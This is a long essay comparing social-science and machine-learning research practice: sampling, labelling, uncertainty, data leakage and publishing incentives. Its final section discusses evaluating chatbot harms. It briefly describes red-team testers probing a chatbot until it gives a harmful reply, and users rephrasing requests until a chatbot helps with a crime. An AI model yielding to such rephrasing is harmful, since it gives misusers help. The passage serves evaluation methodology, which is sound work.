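Social scientists can be right about groups even when predictions about individuals are weak. Lundberg and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate a group's average well even when its members vary widely. Suppose that children of married parents have an average GPA of 3.0 and other children 2.7, with a standard deviation of 0.7 in each group. With 1,000 children in each group, the standard error of the difference is 0.7 × √(2/1,000), or about 0.03 points. The 0.3-point gap is about ten times as large, so a researcher could be very confident that it exists.

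Yet knowing which group a child is in barely helps to predict their GPA. The R² is only 0.04, about the same as for the Challenge's least predictable outcomes. If GPAs follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen child from the lower group would do better than one from the higher group about 38% of the time. This doesn't contradict the difference between the groups.

PreFer's results show the same difference in real data. In the survey's holdout set, 22% of people had a child, but the winning entry's precision and sensitivity imply that it predicted a child for only about 16%. An estimate based only on the share in the training data would have been within one percentage point of the actual figure.

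Even that share was too high for the Netherlands, where the figure was 15%. When people's answers were incomplete, the organisers could often confirm that someone had had a child but not that someone hadn't, so people without a new child were under-represented. The organisers corrected the training data by looking up the missing outcomes in the registers. Without the registers, the data set that gave the best predictions about individuals would have overstated the share of people having children by almost half.

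## How does each goal shape the data and the test of a result?

Researchers who want to predict individual cases can often tolerate data whose mix of cases doesn't match the population, as the Dutch survey showed. When the cases they are looking for are rare, they often distort the mix on purpose.

### Enriching the data with rare cases

Suppose a platform's staff have labelled an archive of 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are threats. A random sample of 2,000 posts would contain about 20 threats, too few for a program to learn the many ways people threaten each other. So a developer keeps all 1,000 threats and adds 1,000 randomly chosen harmless posts.

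The training set is now half threats. A developer could build the same half-and-half set from an archive in which 20% of posts were threats, so nobody can work out the prevalence from the training set alone. The false mix also affects the program's probabilities. Suppose that 9% of the threats and 1% of the harmless posts contain the phrase "you'll regret this":

| | Archive | Balanced training set |
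|---|---|---|
| Threats | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless posts | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| Threats with the phrase | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless posts with the phrase | 990 | 10 |
| Chance that a post with the phrase is a threat | 8.3% | 90% |

A developer who has recorded the sampling rates can undo this. Each threat had a 100% chance of entering the training set and each harmless post a 1 in 99 chance, so each harmless post in the set stands for 99 in the archive. Counting it 99 times gives 1,000 threats among 100,000 posts, which is the original 1%. To correct the probabilities, the developer works with odds, the chance that a post is a threat divided by the chance that it is not:

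> odds in the archive = odds in the training set × (sampling rate for harmless posts / sampling rate for threats)

For posts with the phrase, the odds in the training set are 90 to 10, or 9. Multiplying by 1/99 gives odds of 1/11, which is a probability of 1 in 12, or 8.3%.

Standard statistical software offers both weighting and a correction like this one. According to guidance from SAS, a software company, the two are not equivalent, and weighting seems to work better when the model's formula is wrong. In Zelig, a package for the programming language R, researchers enter the true share of cases, or a range such as 5% to 10% if they don't know it exactly.

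The correction multiplies every post's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change the posts' ranking. A security team with time to read 500 posts a day would read the same 500 either way, so the team's developer can safely discard the prevalence in training. But testing the program on a balanced set too would overstate its precision. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, it would flag 900 of 1,000 threats and 50 of 1,000 harmless posts, a precision of 95%. On the platform, as the earlier example showed, the precision would be 15%.

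Social scientists sometimes enrich their data as well. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) considered outcomes such as wars, which can be thousands of times rarer than their absence. They recommended collecting every war and a small random fraction of the peaceful cases, then correcting for the unequal sampling, which could save up to 99% of the cost of gathering the data. A researcher describing a population can therefore give some items a much higher chance of selection than others, as long as every chance is known. If the developer had picked the harmless posts by hand, perhaps because they looked clearly harmless, no weighting could make the sample represent the archive.

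### Found data and data gathered for a question

When researchers reuse other people's data, the record of how it was chosen is easily lost. In a Communications of the ACM essay, Wallach writes that computer scientists usually work with large digitised data sets, often put together for no particular purpose beyond machine-learning research. Social scientists more often collect data to answer a specific question, which takes so much labour that their data sets have traditionally been small.

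Wallach's own request for emails in North Carolina is an example of gathering data to answer a question. In *Transparency by Conformity*, ben-Aaron, Denny and colleagues, including Wallach and Desmarais, expected that officials who knew other counties had complied would feel pressure to do the same and would be surer that the law allowed it. No existing data could test this, so they created their own. Collins describes the design in *How the Pressure to Conform Could Make Governments More Transparent*. The team first asked 40 counties, and eight complied. Then it asked the other 60 and told half of them which eight had already sent their emails. Of the counties that were told, 35% released emails, compared with 21% of the rest of the 60. The effect was stronger in counties that bordered one of the eight.

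The request produced two data sets. One is the record of replies from all 60 counties in the experiment, which were randomly assigned to receive the note or not. The other is more than half a million emails, which come only from the 25 counties that sent any. Those counties may be better organised than the other 75, or have less to hide, so their emails may not show how the state's county governments usually communicate. A computer scientist who only wanted a large collection of real emails for testing a program could ignore this problem.

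### Searching and collecting

Researchers who study online text often define their data with a keyword search. *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text* (King, Lam and Roberts, 2017) distinguishes "fact finding", where the user wants one or a few good documents, from "collecting", where the user wants every document on a topic. Engineers designed search engines for fact finding. Someone looking up the capital of Montana needs only one page that names it. But a researcher collecting posts about same-sex marriage misses the posts that use different words, and the people who wrote them may hold different opinions. Supporters, for example, often write "marriage equality" instead of "gay marriage".

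King and his co-authors asked 43 people, mostly political science students at a selective college, to list keywords that would pick out posts about Obamacare, the US health-care law, from 10,000 posts containing the word "healthcare". The median list had eight words. The lists contained 149 different words, and 66% of them appeared on only one person's list. No two people wrote the same list.

The researchers repeated the exercise with the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, then measured how positive or negative the posts retrieved by each list were. Some lists made the discussion of the attack look extremely negative, while others made it look fairly positive because they picked up posts about solidarity and heroism. A real study could have started from any of these lists, and it would have described the wrong set of posts however careful the later analysis was.

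People can recall few of the words relevant to a topic but easily recognise them, so King and colleagues built a program that suggests them. The researcher starts with a small set of posts that are definitely on the topic and a larger set that may contain more. A classifier learns to tell the two sets apart. The posts it wrongly assigns from the larger set to the small one are probably on the topic too, so the program suggests their most distinctive words. In a test on the Boston posts, the suggestions included "prayforboston" and "fbi". The method uses a tool for sorting individual documents, including its errors, to define the whole set of posts on a topic.

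### Codebooks and majority votes

Once they have the documents, social scientists who label by hand usually write a codebook, a set of rules that defines each category and gives examples. Two or more coders apply it separately to the same documents, and the researchers measure how far they agree. The plain percentage is misleading when a category is rare. If two coders each label 30 of 1,000 posts as threats, but only 15 of the posts are the same, they still agree on 970 posts, or 97%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

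> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who each picked 3% of the posts at random would agree on 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97, or 94.2% of them. With actual agreement of 97%, kappa is (0.97 − 0.942)/(1 − 0.942), or about 0.48. That is well below the 0.8 that many researchers look for, and they would normally rewrite the codebook or retrain the coders. High agreement shows that people can apply the rules consistently, though the rules may still miss the concept.

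People who build large training sets more often pay several online workers to label each item and keep the majority's answer. This removes most careless mistakes. If each of three workers makes an unrelated mistake on 10% of items, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. But it also discards real disagreement. If exactly one of three workers considers each of 300 ambiguous posts a threat, the majority vote records no threats, while an average of the individual labels would count 100.

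A moderator has to make one decision about each post, so a single label is useful. But for a researcher who wants to know how often people would feel threatened, disagreement among labellers is part of the answer. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) note in *The worst of both worlds* that majority votes discard this information and that machine-learning papers often don't report how people produced the labels. Codebook projects also lose this information if coders discuss their disagreements and save only the final label. Correcting a biased labeller with a random sample of expert labels doesn't help, because the method assumes that each text has one right answer.

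### A score or an interval

Machine-learning researchers trust a model that predicts a holdout set well. Social scientists usually use all their data to estimate an effect, then ask how much of it could be due to chance. Hain and Jurowetzki (2020), in *Introduction to Rare-Event Predictive Modeling for Inferential Statisticians*, write that economists assume a well-designed estimate will hold outside the sample. Economists are used to small data sets, so holding back a large part of one seems wasteful to them. They also like to add a separate term for every person, industry or country. This improves the estimate of the effect they care about, but the model usually predicts new cases very poorly.

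The county experiment shows how an interval works. The note appeared to raise compliance by 14 percentage points, from 21% to 35%. With about 30 counties in each group, the standard error of that difference is

> √(0.35 × 0.65/30 + 0.21 × 0.79/30) ≈ 0.115

or 11.5 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly −8 to 36 points. The interval includes zero, so by this simple calculation a hypothesis test would not find the difference significant. Ben-Aaron and colleagues concluded that the note did affect compliance, but 60 counties are too few to show how large the effect is.

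A benchmark score often comes without a confidence interval. Suppose a new classifier labels 86% of 1,000 held-out posts correctly and an old one labels 85% correctly. They disagree on 60 posts, and the new one is right on 35 of them. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. A company choosing between them might as well take the new one, but the result is weak evidence for a paper's claim that the new method is better.

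*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars and found that nine gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One team had tested its model on data with only 11 outbreaks of war. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen outbreak above a randomly chosen peaceful case, was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95. The model was not significantly better than any of the four alternatives.

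Each field also has a safeguard against picking whichever analysis looks best. Social scientists can preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the results. Machine-learning researchers can test a program on a holdout set, but this safeguard works fully only if they use the set once. A researcher who tests 20 versions of a program, each with a true accuracy of 85%, on the same 1,000 posts can expect the best to score about 87% by luck, if the versions make unrelated errors. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) therefore argues that people who build predictive models should preregister too.

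### Matching mistakes

Hullman and colleagues drew on hundreds of papers to compare what critics say about research in social psychology and in machine learning. Many of the faults come in pairs:

| | Social psychology | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | Researchers drop outliers or redefine variables after seeing which version gives a significant result | Researchers filter the data after seeing which version gives a better score |
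| Aim | Statistical significance | Beating the best previous score |
| Exaggeration | Small, noisy samples inflate the effects that reach significance | Links between training and test data inflate accuracy |
| Reporting | Papers leave out the other analyses that the researchers tried | Papers leave out the other models that the researchers trained |
| Wording | An experiment on students becomes a finding about "people" | A benchmark score becomes a skill, such as "reading comprehension" |

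The comparison shows what the faults have in common but not how often they occur. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (Khan, Sweet and colleagues, 2025) provides some numbers for one of them. It reviews 101 papers on recognising emotions from recordings of brain activity, all using the same public data set. Of the papers whose results could be compared directly, 21 had a table of earlier results. Only four of these 21 reported a published result better than their own, and 13 left out at least three better ones.

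Hullman and colleagues also argue that claims in both fields are often impossible to refute. A psychologist may predict only that one group will score higher than another, without saying by how much, so almost any positive difference counts as support. A machine-learning paper may report that a program scored 91% on a benchmark. New data can't contradict that score, because the claim is only about that benchmark. They could test whether the program would do as well on similar material, but the makers of benchmarks rarely describe the population they sampled well enough for anyone to draw a second sample. The few researchers who have tried found that the original claims no longer held.

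Borrowing the other field's methods will not fix this if researchers treat them as proof of rigour. Hullman and colleagues imagine psychologists who feel safe because they now use a holdout set, and machine-learning researchers who feel safe because they now run significance tests. They add that preregistration cannot rescue an experiment whose measurements are mostly noise. They are more hopeful about machine learning in one respect, because when somebody exposes a weakness in a method, other researchers quickly compete to remove it.

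### When the answers leak into the test

A holdout set is a fair test only if the program has learned nothing from it. Data leakage covers mistakes that break this rule or otherwise make the test easier than the real task. Kapoor and Narayanan sort them into eight types under three headings.

One heading covers poor separation between training and test data. This can happen when developers add artificial examples of a rare category by blending real ones, which is a common practice. If they do this before setting aside the test data, they can end up training the program on blends of the cases they will test it on. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a benchmark about customers who cancel their phone contracts, cites experiments on births and credit-card fraud in which this order inflated accuracy.

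A second type of error is using inputs that give away the answer. For example, one study predicted who had high blood pressure partly from whether they took drugs for it. The remaining errors arise when the test data don't represent the cases the claim is about. A study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

Khan and colleagues measured how much poor separation of training and test data can inflate accuracy. Researchers often cut each recording of brain activity into short pieces to get more examples. If they then divide the pieces at random, parts of the same recording land in both the training and the test data, and the program can score well by recognising the recording. When Khan's team used this method to tell pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, accuracy was about 53% with whole recordings, over 90% with six pieces per recording, and nearly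 100% with 60. When they kept all the pieces of a recording together, accuracy stayed at about 52%, hardly better than chance. They then attached the sensors to a watermelon and gave the recordings random labels. Although there was nothing to predict, accuracy rose again when they divided the pieces at random.

Four of the 12 papers on civil war claimed that complex machine-learning models predicted wars much better than logistic regression, the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes. All four contained leakage. Some, for example, had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

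Kapoor and Narayanan also found 22 reviews by other researchers that reported leakage, covering 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These figures are a lower bound on how many papers have the problem. They cannot show what share of papers have it, because the reviewed papers are not a random sample of all research that uses machine learning.

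Scientists are more exposed to leakage than others who use these methods. In a contest like the Fragile Families Challenge, the organisers keep the answers, so entrants cannot train on them. A company finds out fairly soon if its product works worse than it did in tests. A scientist usually has all the data from the start, and the score may itself be the finding, so an error in it may never show up.

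### Asking researchers to name the population

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist for scientific papers that use machine learning. The 19 researchers who wrote it came from computer science, the social sciences, medicine and other fields, and included Salganik, who helped run the Fragile Families Challenge. Three items cover leakage. The first item on the checklist is about the population to which the paper's claim applies. Later items cover the list or source from which the researchers drew their data, and why it represents that population.

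Someone measuring threats on a platform might name all public posts in English from 2026 as the population, and posts containing any of 12 violent words as the source. They would have difficulty explaining how those posts represent the population, and the question is meant to expose that difficulty. Kapoor and colleagues add that more data won't solve the problem. A bigger sample from an unrepresentative source gives a narrower confidence interval around the same wrong answer, as the Literary Digest election poll showed in 1936.

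Earlier checklists for machine-learning conferences had no question about the population. Kapoor and colleagues explain that research on methods often aims to improve the score on a benchmark, so the researchers may have no wider population in mind. Those checklists did seem to change behaviour in other ways. About half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, included code and data in 2018. The figure rose above 75% in 2019, when the conference introduced a checklist that recommended including them.

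### Have these practices changed?

Machine-learning researchers report uncertainty more often than they used to. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) examined papers on programs that learn from networks and counted those that gave a standard deviation for more than 30% of their results. The share rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has stayed there. Conferences now ask about error bars, and *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (2026), for example, answers by citing 95% intervals over five random divisions of its data. Such intervals show how much a score depends on how the researchers divided the data, but not how the method would perform on data from elsewhere.

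Habits vary between areas, however. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. The sample included 20 papers for each year from 2019 to 2023, drawn at random from database search results. About 45% of the papers used formal statistical inference. The audit found 427 problems of design or reporting, and only one paper had none.

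These computer scientists sampled papers from their own field much as a survey researcher would, so the 45% describes all the relevant papers in the database to within about ten points. Khan and colleagues instead favoured the most-cited papers from each year. They found leakage or a similar error in 87% of the papers they chose. This is strong evidence about prominent papers, but the rate may not hold for less-cited ones.

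Recent medical reviews disagree about how common leakage is. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* found that 25 of 40 studies of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, had processed their data before dividing them. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* examined 95 papers on detecting schizophrenia from brain activity. The median best accuracy was 97% for methods with leakage and 86% for those without. But *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 studies as low risk, based on the papers' own descriptions of their data. None of the errors in the civil war papers was visible from the text, so the true number of faulty studies could be higher.

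The damage from leakage also varies widely. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) deliberately introduced five kinds of leakage into eight data sets. The worst kind raised AUC by 2.4 percentage points on average and two others by 1.5 to 1.9, far less than in the experiment with pieces of recordings. An error of two points would hardly matter to a company that only wants to know whether a program is good enough to use, but it could decide the result of a paper that claims a small advantage for one model over another.

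Checklists may not be enough to prevent this. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites research showing that results affected by leakage reached the conclusions of meta-analyses, studies that pool many papers, despite REFORMS and a similar checklist. It proposes software that blocks any step that would cause leakage, which would protect even researchers who have never heard of the problem. Such software could stop a researcher from processing the test data too early, but it could not determine which population the researcher wants to describe.

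## How do publishing and career rules affect work across the two fields?

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, while social scientists publish mainly in journals and, in some disciplines, books. Members of a joint team may therefore need different kinds of publications from the same study to get a job or a promotion.

### Deadlines and revisions

Machine-learning conferences set fixed dates for submissions and decisions. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* required full papers by 6 May and scheduled decisions for 24 September, less than five months later. The *Call for Papers* for AISTATS, a smaller conference on AI and statistics, sets a submission deadline of 6 October 2026 and a decision date of 20 January 2027.

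Authors can reply to reviewers during this period, but they don't have time for months of extra work. After the NeurIPS 2025 decisions, some authors asked why they could not respond to new objections from the senior researchers handling their papers. The organisers answer in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that giving everyone a fair chance to respond would add weeks and derail the conference.

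They were also handling far more papers than before. Submissions to the main track rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, of which the organisers accepted 24.5%. ICML, another leading conference, received 12,107 submissions in 2025, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, and 24,661 in 2026, of which it accepted 6,552, according to its fact sheet (ICML, 2026). A third conference, ICLR, may have passed both. Hiemstra (2026), a computer scientist, wrote on social media that ICLR 2027 had received 60,000 submissions, and shared a post by another researcher, Denny Zhou, saying that this was more than in all its earlier years combined. ICLR's organisers do not seem to have published a figure.

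Social-science journals accept submissions at any time. An editor sends the article to a few reviewers, who often ask for substantial changes, and the authors may spend months on new analysis before the reviewers read it again. Bo-Christer Björk and David Solomon (2013) measured the delay from submission to publication for 2,700 papers in 135 journals. It averaged nine months in chemistry and 18 in business and economics. Journals now put articles online sooner, which has probably shortened the delay, but repeated review still takes time. A historian, or a sociologist who does fieldwork, may also need a book to get a permanent post.

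### What counts as a contribution

The organisers of ICLR say that reviewers judge whether a paper's evidence supports its claims and whether its finding is new, unexpected and important. They call the second judgement "entirely subjective", because research communities are defined by their shared taste in problems and solutions. In machine learning, the most familiar important result is a new method that beats a baseline (an existing or simpler method) on a benchmark. Reviewers for a social-science journal usually look for a finding about society that supports, limits or contradicts a theory, and the method used to reach it can be decades old.

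A careful description can therefore disappoint both groups. If a team shows that 1% of posts addressed to senators are threats, a conference reviewer may see no new method, and a sociologist may ask what the number explains. Bao and colleagues note that sociologists often criticised early computational social science as too descriptive. Describing a population may be a social scientist's goal, as Hopkins and King wrote, but it is not always enough to get an article published. This was one reason a group of social scientists founded the *Journal of Quantitative Description: Digital Media* in 2021.

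Machine-learning conferences have somewhat widened what they count as a contribution. The NeurIPS 2026 call for papers welcomes interdisciplinary submissions and studies of the limits of existing methods. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026), a trade news article, reports that authors also choose a type of contribution and that reviewers judge novelty within that type. The types include negative results, such as showing that a popular method doesn't work.

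Publishing rules depend on finding suitable reviewers. The NeurIPS organisers admitted in 2025 that their pool of reviewers might not be qualified to judge every topic, because people were joining the field from backgrounds as different as statistical physics and psychology.

### Credit for authors

Author order means different things in the two fields. On a machine-learning paper, the first author usually did most of the work and is often a doctoral student, while the last author usually leads the laboratory. Economists mostly list authors alphabetically. Political scientists and sociologists often list them by contribution, with no special credit for coming last, and their promotion committees may give extra weight to solo-authored work. If a political scientist is listed last of three authors, a machine-learning researcher may assume she led the project, while her own colleagues may assume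 she contributed the least.

A publication may also count for less outside its author's field. Machine-learning researchers treat a NeurIPS paper as a finished publication that can get its author a job, while many social-science departments treat a conference paper as a draft that will later go to a journal. A computer science department, in turn, may see a social-science article that took three years as one item on a short publication list. Universities often assess departments and staff using rankings of journals in their own field, so publishing elsewhere is risky.

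Some journal authors can present their work at NeurIPS without submitting it again. NeurIPS (2026) lists 88 such papers, 80 from two machine-learning journals and eight from the *Annals of Statistics*. This arrangement is meant to connect machine learning with statistics, so an article in a political science journal has no similar route.

A new rule at ICLR affects some social scientists more directly. For 2027, each author may submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review, and qualification depends on a researcher's record at major AI conferences. The organisers introduced the limit to control the large number of weak and AI-generated papers. About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no qualified author, and those that reached full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers by members of the review committee. The organisers concede that the limit may restrict established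 interdisciplinary researchers who have published elsewhere. It won't affect a sociologist who writes with an experienced machine-learning researcher, but two sociologists who wrote three papers on language models together could submit only one.

### One project in both systems

A political scientist who comes up for tenure in three years might work with a doctoral student in machine learning who needs conference papers to get a job. They want to know whether senators receive more threats after controversial votes. If they have a classifier and a first estimate by May 2026, they could write a conference paper about the classifier and a journal article about the votes.

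| Date | Conference paper | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | They submit it to NeurIPS | They submit it to a politics journal |
| 24 September 2026 | NeurIPS rejects it | The reviewers have asked for major changes |
| 6 October 2026 | They submit a revised version to AISTATS | The political scientist starts collecting more data |
| 20 January 2027 | AISTATS rejects it | She is still revising |
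| 22 January 2027 | They submit it to ICML | She is still revising |
| 31 July 2027 | ICML opens, and the student presents the paper | The reviewers are reading the second version |
| November 2027 | | The journal publishes it, if it takes 18 months |

The conference dates are real, and *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027* (Huang, Mairal and colleagues) is the source for the ICML dates. The student gets three attempts in less than nine months but has only days to respond to each rejection. The political scientist gets one long attempt, and if the journal rejects her article after a year, she has to start again elsewhere.

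The two papers' claims also interfere with each other. The conference reviewers want higher scores than the baselines, so the student keeps improving the classifier until each deadline, and every new version changes the labels. If the political scientist's estimate of the rise in threats after a vote falls from 20% to 12% between versions, the two papers may report different results from what looks like the same tool. The political scientist would rather freeze the classifier early and preregister her analysis. But her reviewers may then ask whether the category captures what theorists mean by intimidation. Answering them could require a new codebook, and the student's published score would no longer describe the classifier in her article.

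The collaborators must also decide where to publish the finding about votes. If they put it in the conference paper, the journal may decline an article whose main result is already in print. If they leave it out, the conference paper only presents one more classifier for threats. Adding an author is also harder for the conference paper. A research assistant who relabels posts during the journal revision can become an author, but ICML closes the author list at the abstract deadline and allows additions only in exceptional cases.

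Writing two papers lets each collaborator be first author once. ICML's organisers have acted against "thinly sliced contributions", which *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) defines as large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme. Two papers on different questions should not fall under that definition. However, the two papers might both fail to explain fully why readers should trust an estimate from this classifier, which was the main reason for working together.

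### What does crossing fields cost?

The best-known study of the effect on careers is by Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, a draft of an article published in 2017. They studied 854 scientists at American research centres with ties to industry, and about 32,000 of their articles. They scored each article by the fields of the work it cited:

> interdisciplinarity = 1 − Σ sᵢⱼ × pᵢ × pⱼ

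Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of references from fields i and j, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two fields, which is 1 when i and j are the same field. The sum covers every combination of i and j. Suppose half of an article's references are to computer science and half to sociology, with a similarity of 0.1. The sum is 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.55, so the score is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. If the sociology references were to electrical engineering instead, with a similarity of 0.8, the score would be only 0.1.

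The study compared a scientist at the 20th percentile of interdisciplinarity with one at the 80th. The more interdisciplinary scientist had published fewer articles (24 instead of 26) but received more citations (297 instead of 253). Interdisciplinary work was also riskier, with more articles that were highly cited and more that were hardly cited. Publishing less also leaves fewer articles to cite, and when Leahey and colleagues included this indirect loss, the total effect on citations was slightly negative.

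Citing many fields reduced output only when the fields were far apart. Scientists who published in several fields but kept each paper within one field published more than others, which fits the imagined team's decision to write two papers. Output also fell less for teams that had worked together before.

Leahey and colleagues found little sign that reviewers were responsible for interdisciplinary researchers' lower productivity. At two journals, the median time under review was 85 days, and more interdisciplinary articles took no longer. This evidence is limited because it covers only two journals and only accepted articles. Leahey (2017) still concludes in *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* that the largest hurdle is planning and carrying out the research.

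The study covered mostly engineers and natural scientists and followed their output only to 2005. The loss was smaller in fields where mixing disciplines is common, such as the life sciences. A sociologist working with a computer scientist might lose more than the average because their fields are far apart, but the study did not measure that combination.

Reviewers may matter more when researchers apply for money. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, examined all 18,476 proposals to an Australian grant scheme from 2010 to 2014, including the failures. Applicants had described their projects with codes for 1,238 research fields. The researchers turned the codes into a distance score, from 0 for a single field to 1 for an even split between very different ones, and fitted this formula:

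> chance of funding = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403 × distance))

The estimated success rate is 20.5% for a single-field proposal, 17.4% for one with a distance of 0.5 between fields, and 14.7% for one at the maximum distance. The pattern held in nearly all fields. Proposals with more lead investigators did slightly better, so having a partner from another department did not itself seem to be the problem.

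Bromham and colleagues could not say why interdisciplinary proposals had less funding success. The proposals might be less focused or weaker on average, or reviewers might judge them badly. In *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, Bammer argues for a different review process because specialists in one discipline may not know how to judge a plan for combining several. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require a separate measure of each proposal's quality.

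Later studies complicate both results. Sidney Xiang, Daniel Romero and Misha Teplitskiy (2025) studied about 129,000 submissions to science and engineering journals, including rejected ones. Papers that drew on the literature of several fields were more likely to be accepted, while papers whose topic spanned several fields were less likely. Each difference was about one percentage point for a typical increase in interdisciplinarity. The penalty for mixed topics was smaller at journals that described themselves as interdisciplinary.

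Ye Sun and colleagues (2021) compared British researchers who had won grants across disciplines with similar specialists. The interdisciplinary researchers' publications had less impact at first, contrary to Leahey's finding on citations, but in the long run the researchers won more grants and more money. However, everyone in the study had won at least one grant, so it provides little evidence about people who tried interdisciplinary research and gave up.

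Enrico Berkes and colleagues (2024) give a reason to worry about that group. They followed about 154,000 people with American doctorates in biomedical fields. Among the 1% who were most interdisciplinary at the start of their careers, half had stopped publishing within about eight years. Among moderately interdisciplinary researchers, it took more than 20 years for half to stop. Some may have left for good jobs elsewhere, and very few people are as interdisciplinary as the top 1%. But they stopped early, at the stage when the student and the political scientist in the imagined project would be looking for permanent posts. Sun's long-run gains would come too late to help them.

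### Venues built for both groups

Researchers have created venues that avoid some of these conflicts. Bao and colleagues used several to train their classifier, including the journals *Big Data & Society* and *Journal of Computational Social Science* and the International Conference on Computational Social Science. That conference selects talks from short abstracts and does not publish full papers, so the political scientist could present her finding there and still send it to a journal. The International Conference on Web and Social Media publishes full papers and has let authors revise and resubmit, as journals do.

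FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, also attracts lawyers and social scientists. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that authors will reply to reviewers and revise their papers in a single step for the 2027 conference. This makes the process a little more like a journal's, though the conference still has fixed dates.

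It is hard to tell how well these venues work. Computational papers moved back towards the rest of social science after 2014, so the venues did not permanently cut their authors off from it. But the classifier that tracked those papers was trained on articles from the same venues, so it can show that similar work spread but not whether the venues helped. FAccT began in 2018, yet in 2024 teams with social scientists or humanities scholars still produced only a very small share of the ethical and social discussion in AI papers. That share might have been even lower without FAccT.

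The effect on careers is even less clear. An article in a shared journal may satisfy both authors, but each author's department may value it less than an article in the leading venue in its own field. Bao and colleagues list the attitude of each discipline's top journals toward computational work as a question for future research.

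## How does the mismatch appear in research on the harms of AI?

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot makes lonely people depend on it. Its staff can keep writing difficult conversations until the chatbot gives a reply that would encourage dependence. They can also study a sample of real users, count how many become dependent, and see what those people have in common. The first method shows whether a dangerous failure can happen, and the second shows who is harmed and how often.

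### Why neither answer gives the other

A tester who gets one harmful reply after 500 attempts has proved that the chatbot can produce it, and an engineer can start work on a fix. But the result doesn't show how often users will get such replies, because the tester went looking for one. Suppose the tester writes a set of similar conversations and the chatbot fails in half of them. Suppose also that it handles ten million conversations a month and never fails in ones easier than the test. If 3,000 of the ten million are as difficult as the test, it will fail about 1,500 times a month, and if 100,000 are, it will fail about 50,000 times, though the test score is 50% in both cases.

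Checking ordinary conversations has a limit too. Suppose the staff draw 10,000 of them at random and find no failures. The true rate need not be zero. If it is p, the chance of n conversations in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, researchers rule out any rate that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely, so the highest rate they cannot rule out solves

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

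Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

> p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 10,000 clean conversations, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or up to 3,000 failures in ten million conversations. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the staff would need three million clean conversations. The rule also assumes that they drew the conversations at random and would have noticed every failure.

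The rate of harmful responses in ordinary use may also be the wrong thing to measure, because somebody who wants help with a crime will keep rephrasing the request until the chatbot helps. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat this as a choice of population. A researcher who wants to know what a typical user will encounter should sample typical use, while one building safeguards may do better to sample deliberate misuse. Both choices are legitimate, but a result from one population is weak evidence about the other.

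### One company, two kinds of number

Emotional reliance on chatbots is a useful example because researchers have asked both questions about it. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental-health experts. Its announcement, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), gives numbers for both questions.

OpenAI used more than 1,000 difficult conversations in which users seemed to rely on ChatGPT emotionally to search for failures. An automated grader judged that the August version of the model replied as OpenAI wanted in 50% of them, and the October version in 97%. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

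Choosing cases this way also affects the comparison between versions. If two models each fail in 100 of the same 100,000 conversations, with only ten failures in common, then on a test made of the first model's failures, the first will score 0% and the second 90%, though they fail equally often. Some of the rise from 50% to 97% could have come about like this, but OpenAI's other evidence suggests that much of it was real. The company estimated that undesired replies about emotional reliance fell by about 80% in real traffic, and clinicians who compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, found 42% fewer undesired replies on difficult conversations. However, OpenAI did not publish the starting rate for the 80% fall, which could have been from one reply in ten to one in 50, or from one in 10,000 to one in 50,000.

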